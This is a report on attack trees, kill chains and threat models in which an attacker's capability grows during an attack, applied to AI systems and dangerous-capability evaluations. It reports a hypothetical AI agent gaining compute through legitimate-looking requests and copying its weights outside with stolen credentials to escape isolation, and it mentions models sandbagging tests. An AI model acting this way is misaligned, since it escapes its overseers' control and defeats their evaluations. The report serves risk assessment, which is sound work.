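# Static attack trees and dynamic threat models in which the attacker's capability changes

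## What it means for an attacker's capability to be fixed or changing

A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and against what defences. Security engineers write one before they decide what to protect and how. A bank might model threat actors such as a thief with a copied card, an employee who alters records, and a foreign government that wants the customer list. The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists one definition of *threat actor* written for people ("An individual or a group posing a threat") and a broader one that covers any source of risk with a harmful impact. An AI system fits the broader definition more easily.

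An analyst usually starts from an attacker profile, which states the attacker's skill, money, access and tolerance for risk, and then works out how far such an attacker could get. In a fixed-attacker model, nothing that happens during the attack changes the attacker's ability. Attack trees, which break a goal into subgoals joined by AND and OR, usually work this way, as do kill chains, which list the stages of an attack in order. An analyst can instead treat ability as a capability state, a variable for what the attacker can do now, which the outcome of a step may raise or lower.

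Whether an attacker's capability is treated as fixed or changing affects how people interpret dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do something that a serious harm would require, such as breaking into a server or copying its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to another machine. Most of these evaluations measure starting capability, which is what the system can do before it takes any step of an attack.

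### When the AI system is the attacker

Many threat models that involve AI treat it as a tool that adds to a human attacker's ability. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders preferential access to AI, recommends that such models estimate the cost and feasibility of misuse and the motives, incentives and capabilities of the people who might attempt it.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, distinguish this from the case in which an AI system acts outside human direction and is itself the threat actor. They point out that the usual frameworks for profiling attackers assume human motives, human timescales and human limits on thinking and organisation. They also warn that when the attacker is a machine, words such as "intent" are used for convenience and do not imply anything about what goes on inside it. The same caution applies to the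 word "attacker" throughout this report.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, covers AI agents that a criminal group, a state, an insider or another AI system turns against the infrastructure that hosts them. It adds that the vast majority of security work against this threat would also help if no one were directing the agent. In either case the attacker starts inside, because an agent that writes code, browses the web and calls internal tools already has access that an outside attacker would have to gain.

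An AI system may also be able to increase its capability more easily than a human attacker can. Bollinger and colleagues write that an AI agent's capability, unlike a human adversary's, scales with computing power, so gaining resources makes the agent more capable and creates a feedback loop. This overstates the contrast with humans, since a criminal gang can also turn money into tools and staff. But the gang has to recruit and train people, while an agent can put extra machines to work almost at once. Bollinger and colleagues' profile is a projection, not a measurement, and how much this advantage matters in practice is an empirical question.

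A threat model with an AI actor can still hold capability fixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) names the language-model agent as the threat actor and gives it a set of tools, some safe and some harmful. Calls to the safe tools return errors, and an explicit warning describes the consequences of using the harmful ones. The benchmark tests whether the agent will use the harmful tools anyway. The agent has these tools from the start, so it does not need to acquire new capabilities.

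### Skill, knowledge, access and resources

People use "capability" for at least four things: access, knowledge, resources and skill. A burglar can gain access by stealing a key, knowledge by overhearing the alarm code, resources by buying a drill, and skill by learning to pick locks. Each makes at least one burglary easier, but they differ in how many burglaries they help with and in what a householder can do about them.

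| Component | The burglar | An AI agent | Where it helps | How a defender can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Steals a key | Obtains a password | One door or account | Change the lock or password |
| Knowledge | Learns an alarm code | Reads a network's documentation | One building or network | Change the code or the layout |
| Resources | Buys a drill | Gains computing power or money | Many targets | Seize the drill or close the account |
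| Skill | Learns to pick locks | Trains a more able version of itself | Every target of that type | Hard to undo without stopping the attacker |

Philosophers draw a related distinction between generic and specific abilities. In an example from *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), being able to hit a home run is a generic ability, while being able to hit one on the next pitch is a specific ability, tied to a time. The burglar's skill is largely generic, and access and resources help determine whether he can use it on this house tonight.

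Conventional security testing describes access in more detail than the other three. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) says that testers usually record an attacker's network position, authentication state, privilege level, insider status, physical access and access to the supply chain. It argues that testers of AI-enabled targets must also record how an attacker can influence the target's behaviour, such as by uploading documents or altering its memory.

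Product certification scores each component separately. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a draft guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers sealed devices such as the tachographs that record lorry journeys. Assessors give points for time, expertise, knowledge of the device, access to samples, equipment and window of opportunity, once for devising the attack and once for repeating it. Suppose that devising an attack takes an expert (2 points) up to a month (3) with restricted documents (2), and that a merely proficient person (1) can then repeat it within a day (2) with no further inside information (0). These scores total 10 points before the assessor adds the other factors.

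The assessor must score the attack path as a whole, because adding up separate scores for each step would count the same expertise and tools several times. A single total is sensible for measuring how much effort it takes to attack a device, but it cannot show an attacker who begins as an amateur and becomes proficient halfway through. The guide does allow for one gain in capability, in that someone who repeats an attack using a script left by whoever devised it may need less time and expertise. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, remarks in slides comparing smartcards with connected devices that "multi-part attacks" have had little consideration.

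### Four meanings of "dynamic"

When a security paper has "dynamic" in its title, the word often means that the model puts the attack's steps in order, whether or not the attacker's capability changes. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) uses "dynamic attack tree" for a tree with an added gate whose branches must succeed from left to right. The usage comes from reliability engineering. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Dugan and colleagues invented dynamic fault trees in the early 1990s, and Khand adapted several of their gates to attacks in 2009. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) gives the example of a code-breaker who must intercept a number of messages before computing a secret from them. The gate requires interception to come first, but it has no variable for the code-breaker's ability, which stays the same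 throughout.

In other work, the defenders change. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity* (Chen, Cam and Xu, 2021) studies networks whose owners run different versions of the same software on different machines, so that one flaw does not expose them all. The diversity is "dynamic" because the owners reshuffle the versions over time. In the simulations, reshuffling in response to detected attacks slowed the attacker more than reshuffling on a schedule did. Chen and colleagues define the attacker's capability as the set of exploits available at each phase of the attack. This set can differ between phases, but the attacker would count as changing only if the outcome of one phase determined which exploits were available in the next.

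A model may also be dynamic because the attacker's access grows. An intruder who compromises an application can go on to attack the operating system beneath it, and from there perhaps another computer. The model records what the attacker has compromised so far, and each addition makes further steps possible, even if the attacker's skill stays the same.

The main subject here is the remaining kind of model, in which the attacker's ability itself changes. It is closest to the model of growing access, and the border between them is not perfectly sharp, since a key and a drill both get the burglar through a door. A workable test is whether the gain also helps the attacker in places they have not yet touched. The drill and the skill with locks pass this test because they help the burglar at other houses on the street, while the key to one house does not. Either kind of gain can come from a capability-raising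 step, which is any step whose success makes later steps more likely to succeed, whether or not they require it.

### Change from outside and change from within

An attacker can also become more capable through changes outside the attack, with no effort of its own. ENISA notes that expertise matters less when other people build easy-to-use attack tools and distribute them freely. The University of Washington's *Adversary's Resources* cards (2013), part of a set of prompts for system designers, mention cheaper or more efficient attacks as one opportunity that future technology might give an adversary. When a developer releases a stronger AI model, everyone who builds an agent on it gets a more capable agent.

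Capability changes that come from outside the attack are easier to model than those caused by the attack's own steps. If c₀ is the attacker's starting capability and pᵢ(c) is the chance that an attacker with capability c succeeds at step i, a fixed-attacker model uses pᵢ(c₀) at every step. When a stronger AI model comes out, the analyst replaces c₀ with a higher value and runs the same calculation again. But if the attack's own steps change the attacker's capability, a single value isn't enough. The chance of success at step i is then pᵢ(cᵢ₋₁), where cᵢ₋₁ is the capability after the previous step and depends on how the earlier steps turned out.

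Suppose the burglar has a 10 per cent chance of opening a certain safe by hand and a 60 per cent chance with a drill. A fixed-attacker model of the burglar without a drill gives 10 per cent. If the burglar can first rob a shop to get money for a drill, with a 50 per cent chance of success and no penalty for failure, the chance of opening the safe becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35 per cent. The robbery isn't necessary to open the safe, so an analyst who listed only the necessary steps would leave it out. If a failed robbery means arrest, the chance of opening the safe is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent, and robbing the shop first improves the burglar's chance only when the robbery is more than one in six likely to succeed.

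Whether a change in capability comes from within or from outside depends on what caused it, regardless of who carries it out. Bollinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which an agent inside an AI company obtains more computing power by submitting requests that look legitimate. Staff approve the requests, but the agent's own action caused the gain, so it counts as change from within. A scheduled upgrade that arrived in the same week would be change from outside.

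### Two hard cases: copies and passwords

In the same scenario, the agent uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to outside cloud servers. Each copy is as skilled as the original, so whether the attacker has become more capable depends on whether "the attacker" means one copy or all of them. It makes sense for an evaluator to treat all the copies together as the attacker, since any one of them could do the harm.

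If one copy has chance p of succeeding at a step, and n copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5 per cent and 20 copies, that is about 64 per cent. This probably overstates the chance, because copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 5 per cent, and if the step needs a skill that none of them has, it stays at zero. Twenty copies also need more computing power than one, and a defender is more likely to notice twenty attempts. But copying makes the attacker harder to stop, because several copies are already running elsewhere by the time researchers in the scenario try to isolate the system. Copying therefore adds to the attacker's resources, and it raises capability for steps where repeated attempts, parallel work or survival help.

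Stealing a password gives an attacker more access, which can then increase the attacker's ability. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes how attackers who steal an agent's credentials inherit its authority over the services connected to it. If a stolen password opens a mailbox that holds the network's documentation, or an account that comes with a computing budget, using either would improve the attacker's chances well beyond that account. A model that records only which accounts the attacker holds would miss this gain in ability.

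*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) uses "affordances" for the resources and opportunities that a system's surroundings offer it. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances, and its contextual capabilities are what it can do with those it has now. By these definitions, copies and passwords both extend an attacker's contextual capabilities but leave its absolute capabilities unchanged. The distinction helps identify the cause of a gain, but a gain in contextual capabilities alone still matters, because harm depends on what the attacker can do in the situation it has reached.

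### What an evaluator needs to know

Developers can use a failed test as evidence of safety. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) accepts that showing a model lacks the relevant capabilities supports a case that it will not cause harm on its own initiative. This is an inability argument, which holds that the harm cannot happen because the system fails at a step the harm requires. Under the same guidance, the argument must account for models that deliberately underperform on tests, and for later training or new tools that make a model more capable.

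Those later improvements could come from the developer, or the system could obtain them itself. Sharkey and colleagues give the harmless example of a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, find a calculator and get the right answer. They call addition one of its reachable capabilities. From here on, reachable capability means the highest capability an attacker can attain through steps that are feasible from its starting capability. An evaluator who tested the model's arithmetic without a browser would correctly report that it could not do the sum, but would be wrong to infer that it could not produce the answer once deployed with a browser. For dangerous tasks, the intermediate steps are harder and defenders may block them, so a low initial score is sometimes enough assurance. The evaluator has to find out whether any series of steps the system can already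 take would enable it to pass the test it has just failed.

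## Attack trees and the place they give the attacker

Attack trees, which break a goal down into single actions, are based on the fault trees used in safety engineering. Engineers have used fault trees since 1961 to work out how failures of individual parts can combine to cause an accident. Weiss applied the same structure to security in 1991 with "threat logic trees". *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* reproduces the first of these, which shows ways of gaining administrator privileges on a Unix computer. Salter and colleagues introduced the name "attack tree" in 1998, though many later papers credit it to Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), a magazine article that explains the method with the example of a safe.

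The numbers are harder to estimate for attacks than for accidents. An engineer can measure a valve's failure rate, but whether someone can pick a lock depends on both the lock and who is trying.

### Opening a safe

The goal at the top of Schneier's tree is to open the safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. The goal is an OR node because any one of these is enough. To learn the combination, the attacker can find it written down or get it from the owner, for example by bribery, threats or eavesdropping. Eavesdropping is an AND node because the attacker has to listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

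The analyst gives a value to each leaf (an action at the bottom of the tree) and works upwards. The simplest values are "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if at least one of its children is, and an AND node only if all of them are. With Schneier's values, the two attacks that reach the goal are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

Costs work in a similar way. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. Eavesdropping requires both listening in, which costs $20,000, and getting the owner to say the combination, which costs $40,000, so it costs $60,000 in total.

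An analyst can also combine several values, for instance to find the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment. In Schneier's example this is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the safe's combination. If the owner raises that person's pay so that a successful bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can switch to threats, which presumably cost that much because they involve hiring thugs. Raising the pay beyond the point where a bribe costs $60,000 therefore does not make the cheapest such attack any more expensive.

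Threats were not among the two possible attacks in the first version of the tree. Schneier offers all these values only as illustrations, so the mismatch is harmless, but an analyst assessing a real safe would face the same difficulty, because threats are possible for some attackers and not for others.

### Rules for other quantities

*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* collects the rules for many quantities. The most common are these:

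| Quantity | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | Possible if any child is | Possible if every child is |
| Lowest cost | Cheapest child | Sum of the children |
| Shortest time, one action after another | Fastest child | Sum of the children |
| Shortest time, actions in parallel | Fastest child | Slowest child |
| Lowest skill that is enough | Least demanding child | Most demanding child |
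| Chance of the likeliest attack | Likeliest child | Product of the children |
| Chance that at least one attack succeeds | One minus the product of the children's chances of failure | Product of the children |

If the child nodes succeed with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the last row gives p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ for an AND node and 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) for an OR node.

The same paper gives the example of a thief who wants a PIN code. The thief can steal the notebook that contains it, with a 7 per cent chance of success, or can intercept card transactions (95 per cent) and then break their weak encryption (1 per cent). The second route succeeds with a probability of 0.95 × 0.01, or just under 1 per cent. Stealing the notebook is therefore the attack most likely to succeed, and the chance that at least one of the two works is 1 − 0.93 × 0.9905, or about 7.9 per cent.

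The right answer depends on how the thief behaves. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, Yager distinguished in 2005 between an attacker who tries every available action until one works and an attacker who tries only the most promising action. He thought the first was unrealistic in most situations because it assumes that the attacker can always try again after failing.

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the actions are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another. *Attacker-Parametrised Attack Graphs* (Janse van Rensburg, Nurse and Goldsmith, 2016) gives an example in which multiplying greatly underestimates the attacker's chance of success. An attacker can reach the goal by a route of three steps or a route of five, and each step has a 50 per cent chance. If the steps are independent, the short route succeeds one time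 in eight and the long route one time in 32. But every step on the long route needs the same capability, such as a particular hacking toolkit, and an attacker who has it can do all five. If half of all attackers have the toolkit, the long route works half the time, which is 16 times the original estimate.

The attacker in this example either has the toolkit from the start or never gets it, so its capability does not change. Success at one step suggests success at the next only because the analyst does not know which kind of attacker is present. A step that raised the attacker's capability would create the same kind of link, so the two cases can look the same in a record of past attacks. A defender could tell them apart by taking away whatever the attacker gained from the first step. The attacker would then do worse only if it had relied on that gain.

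### How the attacker enters the calculation

Schneier writes that analysts must "marry attack trees with knowledge about attackers". The attackers' characteristics determine which parts of the tree the analyst has to worry about. Organised criminals can pay for expensive attacks and will risk prison. Terrorists may be willing to die. Bored graduate students who study a system's security usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone.

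The analyst therefore applies the attacker profile once, as a filter, before the attack begins. Mantel and Probst write in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees* that one purpose of Schneier's values is to find the attacks open to an attacker "with a given skill set". Edge and colleagues introduced protection trees in 2006 to help organisations choose defences, and there too the analyst begins by pruning whatever the attacker is assumed to be unable to do. If the attacker is an AI system, an evaluator could set the values by testing the system on each action separately before deployment. The calculation would then use the same scores for every step of the attack.

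A filter based on the attacker's starting budget can miss attacks in which an early step brings in money for a later one. *Attack Trees*, a chapter of a threat modelling textbook (Shostack, 2014), mentions software that finds the attacks an attacker can carry out on a given budget. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) calculates the most damage an attacker can do within a budget, and proves that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. In both cases the budget is an input. Suppose an attacker has $20,000, and an attack consists of a theft that costs $10,000 to carry out, followed by a $40,000 bribe. The filter removes the attack because the total of $50,000 is over budget. But if the theft brings in $50,000, the attacker can pay the bribe.

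Skill has the same problem. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms* gives the example of a pickpocket who must walk next to the victim, which requires a skill of 10. The pickpocket must also either have very fast fingers, which requires 42, or be lucky enough that a traffic accident happens at the right moment, which requires 0. The fast-fingered attack therefore needs a skill of 42 and the lucky one needs 10, so the minimum skill needed is 10. This is the skill the task requires, and the analyst compares it with the thief's own skill afterwards, outside the tree. The paper calls fast fingers "an inherent attacker flair that is always present", so it makes no sense to ask whether the thief acquired it before or after approaching the victim. If a thief had practised on easier victims, an analyst would have to treat him as a different thief.

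### Separating the attacker from the system

Later researchers tried to describe the attacker more explicitly. Pieters, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, in *TRESPASS*, point out that the time an attack step takes reflects both the attacker's skill and the strength of the component under attack. An analyst who has recorded only that time must estimate it again when the threats change. Lenin, Willemson and Sari, in *Attacker profiling in quantitative security assessment based on attack trees*, propose separating the properties of the infrastructure from those of the attacker, so that an analyst can describe the system once and try different attackers against it.

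In the notation used earlier, this replaces the single number for step i with pᵢ(c), the chance of success for an attacker of capability c. A model of a changing attacker also needs a rule for how c changes from one step to the next, but an attacker profile gives a single value of c for the whole attack.

In *Calculating Adversarial Risk from Attack Trees*, Pieters and Davarynejad criticise another assumption in the methods they review, that an attacker who invests more in a step has no better chance of completing it. They find this counterintuitive and propose a framework based on "control strength" instead. The tree is more realistic if investing in a step improves the odds of completing it, but a step that raises the attacker's capability also improves the odds of completing other steps.

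Janse van Rensburg and colleagues go furthest in covering many attackers. They define a profile as a set of capabilities, each of which an attacker either has or lacks. If an exploit costs £500, an attacker with £1,000 can buy it just as one with £1,000,000 can, so the profile only needs to record whether the attacker has more than £500. With n capabilities there are 2ⁿ possible profiles. For each one, the analyst takes an attack graph (a map of the routes through a network) and deletes every step that the profile rules out.

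Their example has five capabilities, which give 32 possible attacker profiles. An attacker with all five has six routes to the goal. If every profile is equally likely, attackers have about 1.19 routes on average, and about 44 per cent have none. The choice of defence also depends on which attackers are considered. Against an attacker with all five capabilities, the most effective step to block cuts the number of routes from six to two. Blocking that step cuts the average across all profiles to 0.75, but blocking a different step cuts it to 0.44.

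The profiles are also useful during an attack. If an intruder appears somewhere that only attackers with a certain capability can reach, the defenders learn that the intruder has it and can work out where else the intruder might go. This changes their estimate of the attacker, but the attacker's capability stays the same. The 32 profiles include every combination of the five capabilities that an attacker might acquire during the attack, but the model has no rule for moving from one profile to another.

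### Adding order, time and defenders

The ordered gate of a "dynamic" attack tree, described earlier, is also called a sequential AND. Mantel and Probst use it to describe a thief who wants to take money from a cash machine. To copy a bank card, the thief installs a card reader and then reads the card's data. The PIN might be in that data, or the thief might install a camera and read the PIN as the customer types it. The thief could also get the card and PIN directly from the customer, in either order. That part of the tree allows four sequences of actions.

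Each sequence lists actions but does not record what the thief knows or owns after each one. Mantel and Probst recognise that an attacker's state can change, for example when she learns a secret, and they define a state as the values stored in a set of locations. But these states belong to a separate model of how the attacker, the system and its surroundings behave. The tree contains only the goals, the actions and their order.

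Order has no effect on the skill calculation either. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms* describes the lowest-skill measure as "oblivious of sequential order", because a task takes the same skill whether or not the attacker has to finish other tasks first. That is true of the task, but the attacker may have learned something from the earlier ones.

In *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees*, Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga (2015) describe static analysis as finding the chance of success for a given "attacker skill set", and extend it to show how that chance grows as the attacker spends more time. They model the chance of completing a step within time t as 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is a constant rate. An analyst who believes the attacker has probability p of finishing the step within time t can set λ = −ln(1 − p)/t.

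Suppose the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of completing a step within 10 hours. The rate is about 0.0105 per hour, which gives a 19 per cent chance within 20 hours and about 65 per cent within 100. With unlimited time the attacker is certain to succeed. But the formula is "memoryless", which means that time already spent has no effect on the chance of success from now on, so an attacker who has failed for 90 hours has the same 10 per cent chance in the next 10 as one who has just started. Real attackers learn from their failures, or discover that the task is beyond them. If an evaluator has put an AI system's chance at a step at zero, the rate is also zero, and in this model the system never completes the step, however long it has.

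Other extensions add a defender. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) describes three ways to attack a server. An insider could use an internal connection and a colleague's credentials, an outsider could attack over the network, or someone could steal the server. A properly configured firewall stops the outsider, so the value of that branch falls from one to zero. The other two branches are still possible, so the attack as a whole is too. The analyst supplies values for the basic actions, and the procedure calculates the values above them in the tree.

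Kumar and colleagues also model the time defenders take to respond. A countermeasure has to detect the attack and then stop it, and each stage takes a random amount of time. They applied this model to an attack by a malicious insider and found that the attacker needed much more time to reach the goal when countermeasures were in place. The attacker's own rates stayed the same throughout.

The attacker can also adapt its plan. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* describes a series of papers, begun by Buldas and others in 2006, in which a rational attacker weighs the gains from an attack against its costs, the chance of getting caught and the penalties. In the first version, the attacker launches every action at once. In later versions, it acts in sequence and can skip actions that earlier results have made pointless. A "fully adaptive" attacker chooses what to try next based on what has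 already worked. Acting in sequence improves the attacker's expected outcome through better choices, but the available actions and their chances of success stay the same.

One method in the survey is a partial exception. In 2010, Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou adapted Boolean logic driven Markov processes from reliability engineering to security. Each leaf follows a random process, and the state of other leaves can determine which process applies. An analyst can specify, for example, that detection reduces the attacker's chance of success at later steps. The same mechanism could presumably represent gains for the attacker too. But Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou acknowledge that the method has trouble with loops, so it is poorly suited to an attacker whose gains keep producing further gains.

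### Why recalculation is not enough

A defender of attack trees can reply that Schneier expects the values to change as attacks become easier and analysts get better information. He recommends recalculating the tree whenever someone discovers a new vulnerability. *ATM* (2023) provides a formal language for such "what if" questions. In one example, the analyst asks for the minimum skill needed to cut off communications with a small satellite, assuming that information gathering and phishing take a skill of 20. The analyst can change the 20 and ask again. If a burglar acquires a drill, it seems the analyst only needs to update the value for opening the safe.

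Trees also have practical advantages that a more complicated model might lose. Schneier's tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email, shows at a glance that recording someone's keystrokes is much easier than breaking the encryption, so doubling the key length achieves little. Other analysts can insert the finished tree into a larger one, using only the value at its top. *How hard can it be? (2024)* uses attack trees to quantify attack campaigns from MITRE, an organisation that catalogues attackers' techniques. Shostack, however, finds trees very hard to create and notes that an analyst can never be sure that one is complete. For example, a tree for a safe might leave out an attacker who pours liquid nitrogen on the metal and hits it with a hammer.

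Recalculating the tree works well when the change comes from outside the attack, such as a newly published video on how to pick a popular lock. But when the burglar may rob a shop to pay for the drill, recalculating gives only the separate chances of opening the safe with and without the drill. To combine them into the correct answer of 35 per cent, the analyst also needs the chance that the robbery succeeds and a rule that connects the robbery to the safe, and the recalculated tree contains neither.

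Reuse depends on keeping such connections out. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms* proves that an analyst can replace any self-contained part of a tree with a single leaf that has the same overall value, without changing the result. This is why an analyst can borrow the PGP tree without studying it. But if success elsewhere in the attack made the attacker better at breaking into email, the PGP tree would no longer have a single value, because its value would depend on what the attacker had already gained.

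### Steps that help but are not required

An ordinary attack tree treats an attack as a set of actions, which succeeds if it satisfies the nodes all the way up to the goal. As *How hard can it be?* explains, adding an action to a successful attack always leaves it successful. An analyst can therefore describe the tree by its minimal attacks, the successful sets that fail if any action is removed. These leave out any action that no successful set needs. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms* gives a tree in which the attacker can succeed by doing *a*, or both *a* and *b*. The only minimal attack is *a* alone, so the description omits *b*.

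This is what happens to the burglar's robbery. Suppose the tree has one leaf for robbing the shop, with a 50 per cent chance of success, and one for opening the safe, with a 10 per cent chance. There are three obvious ways to arrange them:

| Arrangement | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Rob the shop AND open the safe | 5% | The burglar cannot open the safe without the robbery |
| Rob the shop OR open the safe | 55% | The robbery by itself opens the safe |
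| Open the safe, OR rob the shop AND open the safe | 10% | The robbery makes no difference |

None of them gives 35 per cent, because AND and OR determine whether an action counts towards the goal and cannot change another action's chance of success. None of them can show that a failed robbery might get the burglar arrested either, because a failed action contributes nothing.

Shostack's chapter includes a real example, based on threat trees that a university team produced for the US election authorities. To attack voting equipment, the attacker must gather knowledge, from an insider or from the components, and then gain insider access. The tree joins these steps with AND, so in the model an attacker who skips the first cannot succeed. In practice, an attacker with little knowledge might still get lucky, and one with a lot would probably do better at every later step. The tree can record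 only whether the attacker has gathered knowledge, not how much.

Trees can represent some gains that an attacker uses more than once. Suppose a burglar must get through a front door and a back door. A key to the front costs $300, a key to the back costs $400, and a master key that opens both costs $200. Working up the tree one node at a time gives a minimum cost of $400, because it counts the master key once for each door. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms* provides a method that finds the correct answer, $200. The master key fits into a tree because it fully satisfies both subgoals. A drill that raises the chance of opening a safe from 10 to 60 per cent does not fit in the same way, because it does not fully satisfy any subgoal.

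An analyst who foresees the robbery can add a second leaf for opening the safe with a drill. The goal then becomes "open the safe by hand, OR rob the shop AND open the safe with the drill", which has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37 per cent. The extra two points come from letting the burglar try by hand after the drill has failed. This works for one safe and one drill, but the analyst would need a second version of every other action that the drill makes easier.

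## Kill chains and the multiplication of stage probabilities

A kill chain resembles an attack tree with a single AND node whose actions come in a fixed order. Because there is only one path, an analyst can estimate the probability of each stage and multiply the estimates. Several recent attempts to quantify the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks use this method.

The term comes from the US military, whose targeting doctrine lists six steps for attacking an enemy: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), adapted it to computer intrusions. They worked for the defence company Lockheed Martin, and their concern was well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal secrets from the same targets. Their chain has seven stages:

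| Stage | What the intruder does |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses and researches targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites |
| Weaponization | Hides an exploit and a remote-control program in a file such as a PDF |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target, usually by email, website or USB stick |
| Exploitation | Runs the hidden code by using a software flaw or tricking the user |
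| Installation | Installs a backdoor to keep access |
| Command and control | Opens a channel from the victim's machine to an outside server |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data, damages systems, or uses the machine to reach others |

Hutchins and colleagues explain that the military process is called a chain because "any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process". Defenders can therefore stop an attack without stopping its most sophisticated part. An intruder with an exploit for a flaw that nobody else knows about may still fail because the exploit arrives from a server that the defenders already block.

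This is true of a single attempt if every stage is necessary. But an intruder who fails can try again, and Hutchins and colleagues expect this. In their example, one group makes three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a new exploit in the process. In March the group reuses the exploit but gets past the earlier defences by changing how it packages and delivers the file. By June the defenders have protections at every stage from weaponization to command and control. All three attempts fail because at least one protection works each time.

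In this model, the defender does most of the learning. After each attempt, analysts add details such as network addresses and file signatures to their defences. Intruders reuse tools to save money, so each attempt makes the next one easier to stop. The intruder also adapts between attempts, but the chain does not represent what the intruder gains during one. It comes closest in the last stage, when the intruder may use the captured machine to attack others. To follow that attack, the analyst must start another chain from the new position.

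### The chain rule

Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ stand for success at three stages. The chance of completing all three is

P(s₁, s₂, s₃) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂)

where the vertical bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it is true of any three events. It does not require the stages to be independent or the attacker's capability to stay the same. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which multiplies stage probabilities in this way, points out that the rule needs no Markov assumption either, which would mean that each stage depends only on the one before.

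Multiplying success rates measured at the attacker's starting capability gives the wrong result if completing one stage makes the attacker more capable at the next. Suppose an evaluator tests an AI agent on three stages separately, starting afresh each time. The agent obtains a cloud account with a computing budget in 50 per cent of trials, finds a flaw in the target's software in 20 per cent, and breaks in using a known flaw in 10 per cent. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 per cent chance of completing all three stages. But the formula requires the agent's success rate at each stage after it has completed the earlier ones. If the extra computing power lets the agent search more code and rehearse the break-in, its success rates at the later stages might be 60 and 40 per cent. The chance of completing all three is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12 per cent.

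Completing a stage does not always leave the attacker with the same capability. In the notation used earlier, pᵢ(c) is the chance of success at stage i for an attacker of capability c, and cᵢ₋₁ is the capability after the previous stage. The number the chain rule needs is an average over the capabilities the attacker might have by then:

P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) = Σ P(cᵢ₋₁ = c | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) × pᵢ(c), summed over c

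As in the example of attackers who might or might not have a hacking toolkit, this average can change from stage to stage even if no attacker gains any new capability. Suppose 30 per cent of attackers finish their preparations with good tools and the rest with poor ones. At each of the next two stages, good tools give a 60 per cent chance of success and poor tools 10 per cent. The average chance of success at the first stage is 25 per cent, and using that figure for both stages would give about a 6 per cent chance of getting through both. But 72 per cent of the attackers who get through the first stage have good tools, so their average chance at the second is 46 per cent. The correct figure for both stages is therefore 11.5 per cent.

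### Acquiring resources as a stage

Adding a stage in which attackers improve their capability may not solve the problem. ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques, already has such a stage, Resource Development, which is one of its 14 "tactics", or objectives. MITRE defines it as creating, buying or stealing resources such as infrastructure, accounts and capabilities, and notes that these can help in other phases of an attack. For example, attackers can raise their capability by stealing the certificates that software companies use to sign their programs, and can then use those certificates to get past the target's defences.

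But ATT&CK is a catalogue, and it has no figure for how much a stolen certificate helps. An analyst who turns it into a chain has to supply one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models from ATT&CK tactics. Many of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Their most detailed example is a ransomware gang that breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application, then steals its data and encrypts its files. They estimated these chances of success for a gang that gets no significant help from AI:

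| Tactic | What the gang does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scans for vulnerable companies | 100% |
| Resource Development | Obtains exploits, malware and servers | 100% |
| Initial Access | Breaks in through the web application | 60% |
| Execution | Runs its own code | 50% |
| Privilege Escalation | Gains administrator rights | 70% |
| Discovery | Maps the network | 85% |
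| Lateral Movement | Spreads to other machines | 65% |
| Collection | Gathers valuable data | 90% |
| Command and Control | Stays in contact with its malware | 90% |
| Exfiltration | Sends the data out | 85% |
| Impact | Encrypts the files | 80% |
| All of them | | 6.4% |

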